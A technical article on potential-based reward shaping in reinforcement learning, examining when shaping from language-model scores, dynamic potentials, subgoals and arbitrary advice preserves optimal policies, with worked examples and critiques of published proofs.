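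Other robotics groups train vision-language models to estimate progress directly. The project page for *ProcVLM*, one such model for robot manipulation, criticises existing reward models whose training labels come from elapsed time in a recording, because time also passes when a robot is stuck or failing. Used as a potential, a score that depended only on elapsed time would leave the optimal policy unchanged, but it wouldn't help the agent choose between actions, because every action available at a given moment would earn the same shaping reward.

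Another way to tie scores to actual accomplishments is to define milestones. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that carry out household tasks and science experiments by text. For each task, a model reads the description and one successful demonstration, then writes a sequence of milestones with increasing values from 0 to 1. "Locate the cup" might be worth 0.10 and "pick up the cup" 0.25. During training, a second model with fixed parameters estimates from the agent's history which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's value is the potential.

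Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on identifying which of two histories showed more progress. The models averaged 92.5% accuracy, against 50% by chance. They were less accurate at placing a single history on the ladder, averaging 74.7% against 15% to 20% by chance. The model that Zhao and colleagues then used for training placed 87% of household histories and 70% of science histories correctly.

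Zhao and colleagues add the standard shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the base reward for each move, with γ = 0.99, but they discount the rewards that follow an action by a smaller factor, β = 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. Because the two factors differ, the potentials of intermediate states don't cancel. Relative to the discount in use, each move carries an extra 0.0495 × Φ(s'), which is a small version of the missing-discount error. The final potential also isn't zero.

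Unlike Lin and colleagues, they say that their shaping is intentionally not policy-invariant. Their return favours an agent that makes progress early and keeps it over one that reaches the same end but makes its progress later. The distortion is mild in simple cases. An agent that stays forever at a potential of 0.85 collects −0.14 in total, whereas one that completes the task on its next move collects 1.14. The distortion is riskier in tasks where the best route looks unpromising for a while, or where the ladder is wrong, because the agent can then still prefer the ladder's route after training.

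Agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained only on final outcomes in all six combinations of agent and environment, by 5.1 percentage points on average. However, the two methods differ in how they assign credit as well as in their rewards. The outcome-only method gives every step of an attempt the same credit, while the new one credits each step separately. Zhao and colleagues fixed the extra factor at 0.95 without systematically testing other values. Testing a factor of 1, with the final potential set to zero, would have restored the cancellation and shown whether giving up the guarantee helped.

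## Potentials that change: new subgoals, repeated queries and updated models

The theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes that each state keeps the same potential throughout training, but potentials from language models often change. A model may score a state at 0.6 in one reply and at 0.7 in the next. A designer may retrain the network that turns the model's answers into scores. If the model scores progress towards a subgoal, the scores change when the agent finishes that subgoal and starts another. A potential whose values change during training or within an episode is called a dynamic potential.

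A potential that changes over time can still leave the optimal policies unchanged, as long as a state's potential does not change between the agent's arrival in that state and its departure.

### One value for each visit

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved this by adding time to the potential. Their shaping reward is

F(s, t, s', t') = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

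where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t' is the time at which it arrives in s'. If the potential of s has changed since the agent got there, the formula still uses the old value.

To see why this matters, take the state that the agent is in after k moves. Let pₖ be the potential that the program uses for this state when it rewards the agent for arriving, and let qₖ be the potential that it uses for the same state when the agent leaves. Over T moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

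−q₀ + Σ γᵏ(pₖ − qₖ) + γᵀp_T, with k running from 1 to T − 1.

The first term is the same for every policy, and the last term vanishes under the same conditions as for fixed potentials. The middle sum is zero if pₖ and qₖ are equal on every visit. But if they differ on a visit, that visit adds γᵏ(pₖ − qₖ) to the agent's return, and this amount can depend on the agent's actions.

In the corridor with A, B and the goal, suppose B has a potential of 0.5 on the agent's first visit and 0.8 on its second, while A and the goal have 0. An agent that goes to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal receives shaping rewards of 0.45, −0.5, 0.72 and −0.8, which cancel exactly after discounting. If the potential of B instead rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the agent is there, the agent gains 0.45 for arriving and loses 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for leaving, a net loss of 0.27.

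Some researchers had believed that a potential must converge before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko, who trace this view to a 2004 thesis by Laud, tested it with potentials that never converge. A Q-learning agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, receiving −1 per step and 100 at the goal. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potential lay between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than an agent without shaping.

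Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values does not hold for dynamic potentials. Devlin and Kudenko prove that no choice of initial values can reproduce the effect of a dynamic potential, because those values are set before the potential changes. New advice can therefore still influence what the agent explores long after training has begun.

When several agents learn together, the guarantee is weaker. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, but it may affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a small coordination game, pairs of agents without shaping found the best combination less than 10% of the time. Pairs with random dynamic potentials found it more often, and none settled on a combination that was not an equilibrium.

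Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against overinterpreting the 2012 theorem. If the potential depends only on time, one can add time to the state and apply the ordinary theory. But if it depends on the learner's estimates or memory, the state would have to include those as well, and a result about that much larger state is not a result about the original task. This warning applies to claims about the Q-values of individual states. The cancellation along a path does not need the larger state, because each episode's return still shifts by −Φ(s₀, t₀), which is fixed before the agent acts.

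### Asking the model twice

The most direct way to program a language-model potential is to query the model twice per move, once about the state the agent left and once about the state it entered. The program then scores every visit twice, first as the new state and one move later as the old one. The two scores may differ because a language model's output is usually partly random.

If the differences average zero whatever the agent does, the expected return does not change. However, the return becomes noisier. Suppose that each answer contains an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. Over a long episode, the leftover errors have a variance of about

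2σ²γ² / (1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this gives a standard deviation of about 1, which is as large as a typical reward for finishing the task. If the program saves the first answer for each state and reuses it when the agent leaves that state, all the errors cancel except the one in the starting state's score, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. Individual rewards are as noisy as before, so learning may still be slow, as it was in the maze.

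Systematic differences are worse because they change the expected return. Suppose the prompt describes the old state first and the new state second, and the model favours whatever comes second, as Ovis2 usually did with pairs of pictures. If every state in the corridor scores 0.2 higher on arrival than on departure, an agent that walks back and forth for ever collects

0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.8.

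An agent that finishes earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.08, so looping is again the better policy. Any gap above 1/9 causes this.

Saving the answer removes this problem too. It also halves the number of queries, since the program needs only one new score per move. If the model returns text that can't be read as a number, the program can substitute 0, provided it does so both times it uses that score.

### Retraining the potential

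Saving one score per visit is enough for an agent that learns from each move as it happens and then discards it. Many agents instead keep past moves in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them. If the buffer holds shaped rewards, each reward reflects the potential at the time of the move.

Suppose the actions "left" and "right" in state s both end the episode with a reward of 1. The agent tried "left" when Φ(s) was 0.2 and "right" after retraining had raised Φ(s) to 0.6, so the store contains shaped rewards of 0.8 for "left" and 0.4 for "right". Each visit had a single potential, as the theorem requires, but a learner that compares the two records will prefer "left" even though both actions earn the same reward. The error fades only as the agent tries both actions under the same potential and new records replace the old ones.

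The remedy is to relabel the stored moves. The program stores the base reward and, whenever it samples a move, recalculates the shaping reward with the current potential for both states. Both actions in the example then have a reward of 0.4. The program has to update both terms because, as Bahrpeyma points out, a reward with a new Φ(s') and an old Φ(s) breaks the cancellation. Similarly, algorithms that add up the rewards of several moves before each update can use either the potentials saved at the time or the current potential, but they should not mix the two.

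VLM-PBRS, which learns a potential from comparisons of pictures, relabels its stored rewards after each retraining. Müller and Kudenko cite Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem in support, but Bahrpeyma regards their claim as unproven. If the program refreshes both potential terms, the learner faces a new fixed potential after each retraining, which is not the single process that Devlin and Kudenko analysed. This objection seems less serious than it sounds, because by the original theorem the problem has the same optimal policies under each fixed potential.

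Wiewiora's argument shows what happens at the moment of the switch, at least for the table-based Q-learners that it covers. Let U(s, a) be the shaped estimate plus the current potential of s. Between retrainings, U follows exactly the updates of an agent without shaping. When the potential changes from Φ_old to Φ_new, the shaped estimates stay where they are, so U jumps by

Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s).

Retraining with full relabelling is therefore equivalent to adding this difference to every estimate for s in an unshaped agent. The ranking of the actions in s does not immediately change, but actions that lead to s will look better or worse until further experience corrects the estimates. Each retraining thus biases exploration anew, and the bias fades if the agent has time to learn before the next one.

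Neural networks complicate this, because a correction for one state also alters the estimates for others. Bahrpeyma compares several ways of handling stored experience and finds a drawback in each. Keeping the original potentials preserves the reward the agent received but mixes many versions of the potentials in one sample. Relabelling removes the mixture but changes the values the network is trying to fit. Clearing the store after each retraining avoids both problems but discards experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled experiment that compares these options.

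A designer can avoid the question by freezing the potential. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a network that estimates how much text a language model has left to write, on a scale from −1 to 0. They suggest that it could serve as a potential, with 0 at the end of the text, but they have not trained a model this way. They advise freezing the network first, because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a potential that changes alongside the policy. The 2012 theorem does not require freezing, but freezing removes the need for relabeling. However, the estimates reflect the writing habits of the model that produced the training data, so they will become less accurate, and perhaps less helpful, as the policy changes.

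A potential can also be useful while it is constantly retrained. In *APF+* (Chen and Schomaker, 2025), the potential comes from the agent's own record rather than from language. A network learns whether a state appears more often in the best 20% of past episodes or in the rest, and it trains again after every episode. The agent learns from a store of 50,000 moves, so the potential changes many times while a given move remains in the store. Across 20 Atari games, the agent finished with significantly higher rewards than the same learner without shaping in 14 games and lower rewards in 3. The experiments did not test whether the optimal policies stayed the same.

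### When the subgoal changes

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) describes a system in which a language model breaks a task into subgoals and a reinforcement learning agent carries them out. In the paper's motivating example, the instruction is to bring a mug from the kitchen, rinsing it first if it is dirty, and the subgoals include going to the kitchen and finding the mug. The language model also scores how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g, from 0 to 1. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score multiplied by a constant c.

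To analyse the system, Hounwanou and colleagues define a goal-augmented Markov decision process, in which each state is a pair (s, g) of an environment state and a subgoal. After each move, the environment determines the next state s', and a separate rule determines the next subgoal g'. The rule usually keeps the current subgoal until a completion test succeeds, then moves to the next one. The model can also write a new plan, either at regular intervals or when the agent has spent too long on one subgoal.

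Their Proposition 4.1 states that, for any bounded Φ, every optimal policy of this process gives an optimal policy of the original task. The shaping reward in the proposition is

γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g).

The proof applies the theorem of Ng and colleagues to the enlarged state. According to this argument, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀, g₀) plus a term that vanishes, and the rule for changing subgoals makes no difference.

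That claim is wrong whenever the subgoal changes. In the enlarged process, the agent moves from (s, g) to (s', g'), so a difference of potentials would have g' in its first term. The formula in the proposition has g in both. On arrival, the program scores the new state against the old subgoal, and on the next move it scores the same state against the new one. In the notation used above, p is Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ) and q is Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁), so each change of subgoal leaves

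γᵗ⁺¹[Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ) − Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁)]

in the return. The published algorithm has the same fault. It calculates the shaping reward with the old subgoal, then checks whether the agent has completed it, and begins the next move with the new one.

The leftover matters because it rewards the agent for completing subgoals. Suppose a robot's task is to leave a building, and it is standing at the exit. The planner has produced two subgoals, "pick up the umbrella" and "leave the building", although the task does not require an umbrella. Leaving at once earns a return of 1. Picking up the umbrella first takes one extra move, which reduces the return to 0.9 when γ = 0.9. The score for the umbrella subgoal is 0 at the start and 1 once the robot has the umbrella, and the score for the second subgoal is 0 at that point. The potential is 0 when the episode ends, and c = 1.

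| | Base reward only | γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g) added | γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for picking up the umbrella | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward for then leaving | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Return with the umbrella | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Return from leaving at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the published formula, the optimal policy is to fetch the umbrella. With g' in the first term, the returns are again 0.9 and 1, so the robot should leave at once. In this example, the published formula changes the optimal policy whenever c is above 1/9.

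Replanning also lets the robot collect reward for a subgoal it never finishes. Suppose the robot brings its score on a subgoal up to 0.8 and then waits until the subgoal times out. The model writes a new plan, and the robot's position scores 0.1 on the first subgoal of that plan. The robot keeps the difference of 0.7, discounted to the time of the change. If the scores are reversed, it receives a penalty for a change of plan that may have been sensible.

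### Why the published tests did not reveal the error

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their proposition on a problem with three states. Moving forward twice reaches the end and gives a reward of 1, while staying at the start gives −0.1 each time. They compared all four deterministic policies under four potentials, one of which had values up to 20 times the base reward, and the same policy was best every time. This is a reasonable check of the original theorem, but the problem has no subgoals, so it cannot test the step that fails.

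The check also has a mistake in how it handles the end of the episode. If every nonterminal state has a potential of 1 and the terminal potential is 0, the shaped value of the best policy should be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Hounwanou and colleagues report 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the terminal state must also have had a potential of 1. This did not change the optimal policy. But if the terminal state had a potential of −3 and the others 0, finishing would be worth 0.9 − 2.43 = −1.53 and staying at the start forever would be worth −1, so the check would have found a different optimal policy.

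They also ran a small trial in a grid world where the agent must use a key to open a door. They turned the shaping off because making about two model queries per step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent with a planner succeeded in 9.3% of episodes and an ordinary agent in 28.1%, but with three runs each and far too little training, the difference means little. The agent with the planner never advanced to a second subgoal, because the completion test checked for phrases such as "unlock the door" while the model wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again". The trial therefore tested neither the shaping reward nor a change of subgoal.

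A separate audit by Hounwanou and colleagues suggests how often needless subgoals might occur. They asked Qwen-2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters, to plan 20 grid-world tasks, and compared its plans with their own lists of subgoals. On average, the plans covered 54.8% of the hand-written subgoals. They contained 8 subgoals each, compared with about 3.6 in the hand-written lists, and 5.3 of the 8 matched nothing on those lists. The matching rule compared words, so some of the unmatched subgoals were probably sensible small steps that were worded differently. Still, an agent that earns a bonus for each completed subgoal would have many opportunities to be rewarded for things the task does not require.

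### Keeping the subgoal inside the potential

The proposition needs only a small repair. The program should first decide whether the subgoal changes and then calculate

γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g).

Bahrpeyma treats a potential that depends on the current step of a plan as a fixed potential on an enlarged state. When the agent starts a new subgoal, the scoring rule stays the same and only its subgoal input changes. On this view, the original 1999 theorem is sufficient, and g' clearly belongs to the next state. The repair also saves queries, because the program scores each new state once, against the subgoal the agent will pursue next, and reuses that score on the following move.

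The enlarged state must contain everything that affects the choice of the next subgoal. In the algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues, that includes the rest of the plan, the time already spent on the current subgoal and the time until the next scheduled replanning. Their agent sees only s and g. The shaping rewards still cancel along every path, but an agent without this other information may confuse visits to the same s and g that have different futures, much as LEARN's agents could confuse visits with different histories.

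The corrected formula leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it can penalize the agent for completing a subgoal. A robot with a score of 0.9 on one subgoal loses 0.9 when it completes that subgoal if its score on the next one is 0. The designer can avoid this penalty by adding the number of completed subgoals to the score, as PRM4RL does for robot arms. Picking up the umbrella then raises the potential from 0 to 1 and earns 0.9 immediately. Leaving the building afterwards earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the return is still 0.9, and the robot does better to leave without the umbrella.

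## Turning an arbitrary advice reward into a potential

Some advice rates actions instead of states. An adviser may give a robot +1 whenever it goes right, or a language model may give +1 for every action that seems to follow an instruction. These rewards are not potentials over states, and there is no obvious way to turn them into one. Adding them to the base reward can again make the agent loop, for example by moving right and left forever.

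### Potentials over actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. If the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s' and then takes a', its shaping reward for the first move is

F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where Φ is 0 once the episode has ended. This form is called look-ahead advice, because it uses the agent's next action.

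The shaping rewards still cancel along a path, but the remainder is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's choice of a₀. The identity for Q-values becomes

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a),

so a different number may come off each action in the same state, and the ranking of the actions can change.

In the earlier corridor with A, B and the goal, with γ = 0.9, going on from B to the goal is worth 1 and going back to A is worth 0.81. The adviser recommends going on, so the designer sets Φ(B, on) = 0.5 and leaves every other potential at 0. The shaped Q-values at B are then 0.5 for going on and 0.81 for going back. An agent that picks the action with the highest shaped Q-value therefore goes back, despite the advice.

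To correct this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing an action. It picks the action with the highest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a), and these sums are 1 and 0.81, as before.

This raises the question of what the advice still does. Suppose the agent learns with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that corrects each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next. Write α for the learning rate, r for the base reward and U(s, a) for Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Substituting the shaping reward into Sarsa's update gives

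U(s, a) ← U(s, a) + α[r + γU(s', a') − U(s, a)].

This is ordinary Sarsa on the base reward, except that U starts at Φ if Q' starts at zero. A fixed potential over actions is therefore a set of initial estimates, as Wiewiora showed for potentials over states. When the agent first reaches B, it rates going on at 0.5 and going back at 0, so it tries going on first. It then corrects both estimates from experience.

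### Learning a potential from the advice

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) objects that this scheme does not let an adviser reward an action directly. If the adviser sets Φ(s, a) = 1 for a good action and 0 everywhere else, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1 for taking that action. This is less harmful than it seems, because an agent that adds Φ back starts with a preference of 1 for the action, and the −1 only cancels that preference. But an adviser who wants the agent to receive +1 would have to choose suitable potentials for all the state-action pairs that might come next, which requires knowledge of the environment.

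Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), finds those potentials automatically. Let R†(s, a) be the advice reward. The aim is a potential for which

γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) ≈ R†(s, a).

Rearranged, this is Φ(s, a) ≈ −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s', a'), which has the form of a Bellman equation. It describes the value of an action for an agent whose reward is the advice with its sign reversed. A program can learn such values in the usual way, so DPBA runs a second learner beside the main one. Both tables start at zero, and each move has four steps:

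1. The agent takes action a in state s, receives the base reward and the advice reward, arrives in s' and chooses its next action a'.
2. The second learner changes Φ(s, a) by β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)], where β is its learning rate.
3. The program calculates the shaping reward γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), with the new value of the first term and the old value of the second.
4. The main learner updates Q'(s, a) with the base reward plus the shaping reward.

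The agent then chooses actions by Q' alone. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that it need not add Φ back, because Φ starts at zero.

All potentials start at zero, so the shaping reward is zero on the first move, and the advice takes effect gradually as Φ is learned. Harutyunyan and colleagues require the ratio α/β to shrink towards zero, so that Φ converges faster than Q' and the main learner learns from a nearly converged potential. Their convergence argument also assumes a consistent adviser, and they leave inconsistent human rewards to later work. A language model that scores the same action differently on different occasions raises the same difficulty.

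### Why the converged potential reproduces the advice

Once Φ has converged for the agent's current policy, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')],

where E stands for the average over what may happen next. Putting this into the shaping reward gives

F = R†(s, a) + γ(Φ(s', a') − E[Φ(s', a')]).

The bracketed term averages to zero, so the expected shaping reward equals the advice reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove this and present it as the method's main advantage, because it lets the adviser specify the reward that the agent effectively receives.

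They also say that the bracket further encourages transitions that turn out better than expected, which is misleading because Φ is the value of the negated advice. An unusually high Φ(s', a') means the agent has landed somewhere with less advice reward ahead than usual, and the bracket compensates the agent for this. Once Φ has converged, the discounted shaping rewards from (s, a) onwards add up to −Φ(s, a) on every path, which is the total advice reward the agent could expect when it took the action.

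That total is what causes the trouble. Since Q' = Q − Φ, and −Φ is the expected discounted sum of advice rewards,

Q'(s, a) = expected base reward + expected advice reward,

with both sums discounted. An agent that is greedy on Q' is therefore maximising the base reward plus the advice. It has the same objective as an agent that receives the two added together, and DPBA has reached that objective by a longer route.

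Yet Harutyunyan and colleagues also claim policy invariance. They add up the shaping rewards from time 0 and find that every term cancels except −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the initial potential. Because Φ₀ is zero, they conclude that the shaped and base Q-values are equal.

### Tests in which the advice was good

The contradiction did not show up in the 2015 experiments. In the first, an agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal. The adviser gave +1 for every move right or down. When Harutyunyan and colleagues added this advice directly to the reward, the agent did worse as training went on, because it learned to collect the advice reward without finishing. An agent given the same advice through DPBA learned to reach the goal considerably faster than one without advice.

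The theory predicts that this success would not have lasted. Let the goal be worth 1, and use their discount of 0.99. For an agent one step to the left of the goal, finishing is worth 1 for the goal and 1 for moving right. If it first steps left and then returns and finishes, it earns

0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × 2 = 2.95.

An agent with accurate shaped Q-values should therefore turn away at the last moment. Training lasted 100 episodes, presumably too few for the Q-values to become accurate. The shaping reward grows from zero, and the main learner's learning rate α shrank exponentially, which stops learning sooner than the standard convergence proofs allow.

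The second experiment used cart-pole, a benchmark in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The base reward was a penalty for dropping the pole, and an episode ended in success after 10,000 steps. The adviser gave a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole was leaning. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared five agents over 50 runs, both with each agent's best discount and with a common discount of 0.8. The table gives the average number of steps each agent kept the pole balanced in the last tenth of training.

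| Agent | Best discount | Steps at best discount | Steps at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 0.8 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice reward used as Φ(s, a) | 0.99 | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| DPBA | 0.4 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

DPBA came first in both columns. However, cart-pole is a poor test of invariance because the advice is nearly a complete solution to the task. With a discount of 0.4, a penalty ten steps ahead is scaled down to about 0.0001 of its size, so the base reward hardly affects what the agent does until the pole is about to fall, and the agent succeeds mainly by following the advice. The result is good evidence that DPBA delivers the advice to the learner, but it doesn't show what would happen if the advice were wrong.

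At the common discount, DPBA did much better than direct addition, although both methods have the same objective once Φ has converged. The advantage presumably comes from how the agents learn before then, for instance because the advice is introduced gradually.

The third agent used the advice reward itself as a potential over actions, and it managed only 80 steps at the common discount. Harutyunyan and colleagues do not mention adding the potential back for this agent. If they left that step out, shaping would have lowered the Q-value of each recommended push by 0.1, which might explain the poor result.

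Harutyunyan and colleagues rightly object to adding the advice reward directly to the base reward in cart-pole. An agent that holds the pole perfectly upright is optimal under the base reward, but it collects no advice reward because the pole never leans. Direct addition therefore makes this policy inferior to one that lets the pole wobble. Their own result on the expected shaping reward implies that a converged DPBA also makes it inferior.

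### The missing correction

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. Harutyunyan, first author on the DPBA paper, co-wrote this critique.

The sum that starts at time 0 is correct, but it applies only to the first state and action of the agent's life. The agent meets other states later, and returns to the same ones many times. If it takes action a in state s at time t, the shaping rewards from then on add up to −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the potential at that time. The identity is therefore

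Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a),

and the agent has to add back the current potential. Starting Φ at zero does not help, because the second learner immediately begins to change it.

A dynamic potential over states needs no such correction, because it lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. DPBA needs a potential over actions because the advice is about actions, so the amount subtracted from each value depends on the action.

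As with potentials over states, the cancellation does not require Φ to converge. Convergence only determines how closely the shaping reward matches the advice. If an agent lacks the correction, a closer match therefore moves its objective further from the base reward.

### A grid with four cells

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a two-by-two grid. Each episode starts in the same cell and lasts at most 100 steps. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, with a discount factor of 0.3. A bad adviser gives +1 for moving away from the goal.

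Suppose the start is diagonally opposite the goal, so that the shortest route takes two moves, and the adviser rewards each step from a cell beside the goal back to the start. An agent beside the goal can finish, which is worth 1. It can also step back, return, step back again and so on, earning the advice reward on every other move:

1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.09) = 1.10.

Looping is worth more than finishing, so an agent that maximises the base reward plus the advice will never finish. The table shows this case for a DPBA agent that has learned to loop and is next to the goal.

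| Action | Base Q-value | Φ_t | Shaped Q-value | Shaped Q-value plus Φ_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step to the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step back to the start | 0 | −1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

The agent steps back under the 2015 rule, which uses the fourth column, and goes to the goal under the corrected rule, which uses the last column. Even an agent that already knew how to finish would soon abandon the shortest route under the 2015 rule, because stepping back once before finishing would earn it 1 + 0.3² × 1 = 1.09.

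In the experiment, the DPBA agent did not converge to the optimal policy over 50 runs, while the corrected agent and an agent without advice both did. Behboudian and colleagues then raised the initial share of random actions from 10% to 30% and 50%, in case the DPBA agent had settled on a policy too early, but it still failed.

Looping is better by only 0.10 here because the discount factor is low. The loop's value is 1/(1 − γ²), which is greater than 1 for any positive discount factor and reaches about 50 at γ = 0.99.

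### Two promises that conflict

The mistake in the proof is a single subscript, but no correction could make both of the 2015 claims true. If the expected shaping reward equals the advice reward for every action, the agent is maximising the base reward plus the advice. Ng and colleagues proved that an added reward that is not a difference of potentials will change the optimal policy in some environment. No method can therefore keep the full effect of arbitrary advice on the objective and also guarantee the original optimal policy.

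Advice that is already a difference of potentials needs no conversion. For any other advice, a method that leaves the optimal policy unchanged may let the advice influence which actions the agent tries first and how soon it finds the goal, but must remove its influence on the agent's final choice.

### Why the corrected method learns slowly

Behboudian and colleagues require a method of this kind to accept any advice reward, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. The original DPBA meets the first and third requirements. They repeated its two experiments, with a somewhat different version of cart-pole, and confirmed that good advice made the agent learn faster.

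The corrected version meets the first two requirements but fails the third. In the four-cell grid, Behboudian and colleagues replaced the bad adviser with a good one that gave +1 for moving towards the goal. The corrected agent found the optimal policy, but took longer to find it than an agent with no advice.

Their explanation is that the potential keeps changing. Positive advice drives Φ below zero because Φ is learned from the negated advice. The shaped Q-values contain shaping rewards from earlier moves, when Φ was less negative, while the correction adds the latest and most negative Φ. The recommended action therefore looks worse than it should.

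A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Take an action that earns +1 in advice and no base reward, followed by nothing of interest, and use the learning rates that worked best for the corrected agent with good advice, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. On the first try, the shaping reward is 0, so Q' stays at 0, while Φ falls to −0.1. The agent now rates the recommended action at −0.1 and any untried action at 0. After n tries, the rating is

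Q' + Φ = 0.8ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ.

The rating reaches its lowest point of −0.27 after six tries and is still at −0.11 after twenty. It eventually returns to zero, as policy invariance requires, but until then the agent avoids the action the adviser recommended.

Each move applies an ordinary Sarsa update to U, the sum of the shaped Q-value and the potential, and then adds the change in Φ(s, a). Retraining a potential over states causes a similar jump, but it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Here each action's value shifts separately, and the values of the recommended actions fall.

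With bad advice, the same mechanism should push the agent away from the wrong actions. This may help explain why, in the master's thesis *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, 2020), the corrected agent coped with the bad adviser about as well as the method meant to replace it.

The calculation also suggests a possible repair, which is to train Φ on the advice itself instead of its negation. Each change in Φ would then raise the rating of a recommended action. An agent that added back the current potential would still end up with the base ranking, and the recommended action would get a temporary bonus of up to 0.27 in the example. Behboudian and colleagues chose a simpler approach that leaves the reward unchanged.

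### Advice that fades out

In policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the main learner receives only the base reward. A second learner estimates the total advice reward that each action will bring, as in DPBA, but the program uses these estimates only when the agent chooses an action. With Φ learned from the negated advice, the agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Since −Φ is the expected total of future advice, this adds a preference for actions that lead to a higher total. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches 0 after C episodes. The version in Behboudian's thesis learns Φ from the advice directly and adds it, which is equivalent. It also stops updating Φ once ξ reaches 0, so the agent needs no advice after that.

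The optimal policy is unchanged because, after C episodes, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner with the original reward, and its initial estimates are whatever it has learned so far. It converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as any other Sarsa learner, provided that it keeps exploring and has enough training left. Because there is no shaping reward, the designer cannot break the guarantee by omitting a discount or giving a terminal state the wrong potential.

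While ξ is above zero, the agent can still follow advice into a loop. In the four-cell grid, an agent with accurate estimates values stepping to the goal at 1, and stepping back before going straight to the goal at 0.09 + ξ. It therefore prefers to step back while ξ is above 0.91. When C = 5, ξ falls below this threshold in the second episode. With a discount of 0.99, the threshold would be only 0.02, and the agent could keep looping for almost the whole fade. The total advice can be much larger than any available base reward, so even a small weight may dominate the agent's choices.

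Behboudian and colleagues compare PIES with two earlier methods that can also bias an agent's choice of actions. TAMER fits a model to an adviser's immediate rewards, and some variants use that model to bias the agent's choices. Heuristically accelerated Q-learning uses a heuristic function for the same purpose. PIES differs in that it estimates the long-term total of the advice and emphasizes reducing the bias to zero, which ensures that the optimal policy stays the same.

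In the experiments, PIES met all three requirements. With the bad adviser in the four-cell grid, the agent found the optimal policy. With the good adviser, it learned faster than an agent without advice, though only slightly, because the task takes so few episodes anyway. The improvement was clearer in the 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole, where the corrected DPBA again failed to speed up learning. These results show that PIES is better than both no advice and the corrected DPBA. Behboudian and colleagues did not include the original DPBA in these last comparisons, so the results do not show whether PIES exploits good advice as well as the flawed original does.

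They also tuned the fade to the quality of the advice. For the four-cell grid, they tried C values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 and reported the best one for each adviser, which was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. In the larger tasks, where all the advice was good, the best values were 100 for the grid and 200 for cart-pole.

A designer who takes advice from a language model on a new task usually does not know how good it is. Choosing C badly doesn't affect the final policy, since the bias disappears in any case, but it slows learning. A long fade prolongs the effect of bad advice, and a short one discards good advice early. A single weight also treats all the advice alike, so if a language model judges actions well in the kitchen and badly in the hall, PIES fades both sets of judgements at the same rate.

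## Cancelling advice within an episode, and process rewards for language models

PIES keeps the advice out of the reward and fades its influence over many episodes. Another way to use arbitrary advice is to add it to the reward when the adviser gives it, then subtract the same amount before the episode ends. The agent still gets the advice immediately, but its return for the episode does not change.

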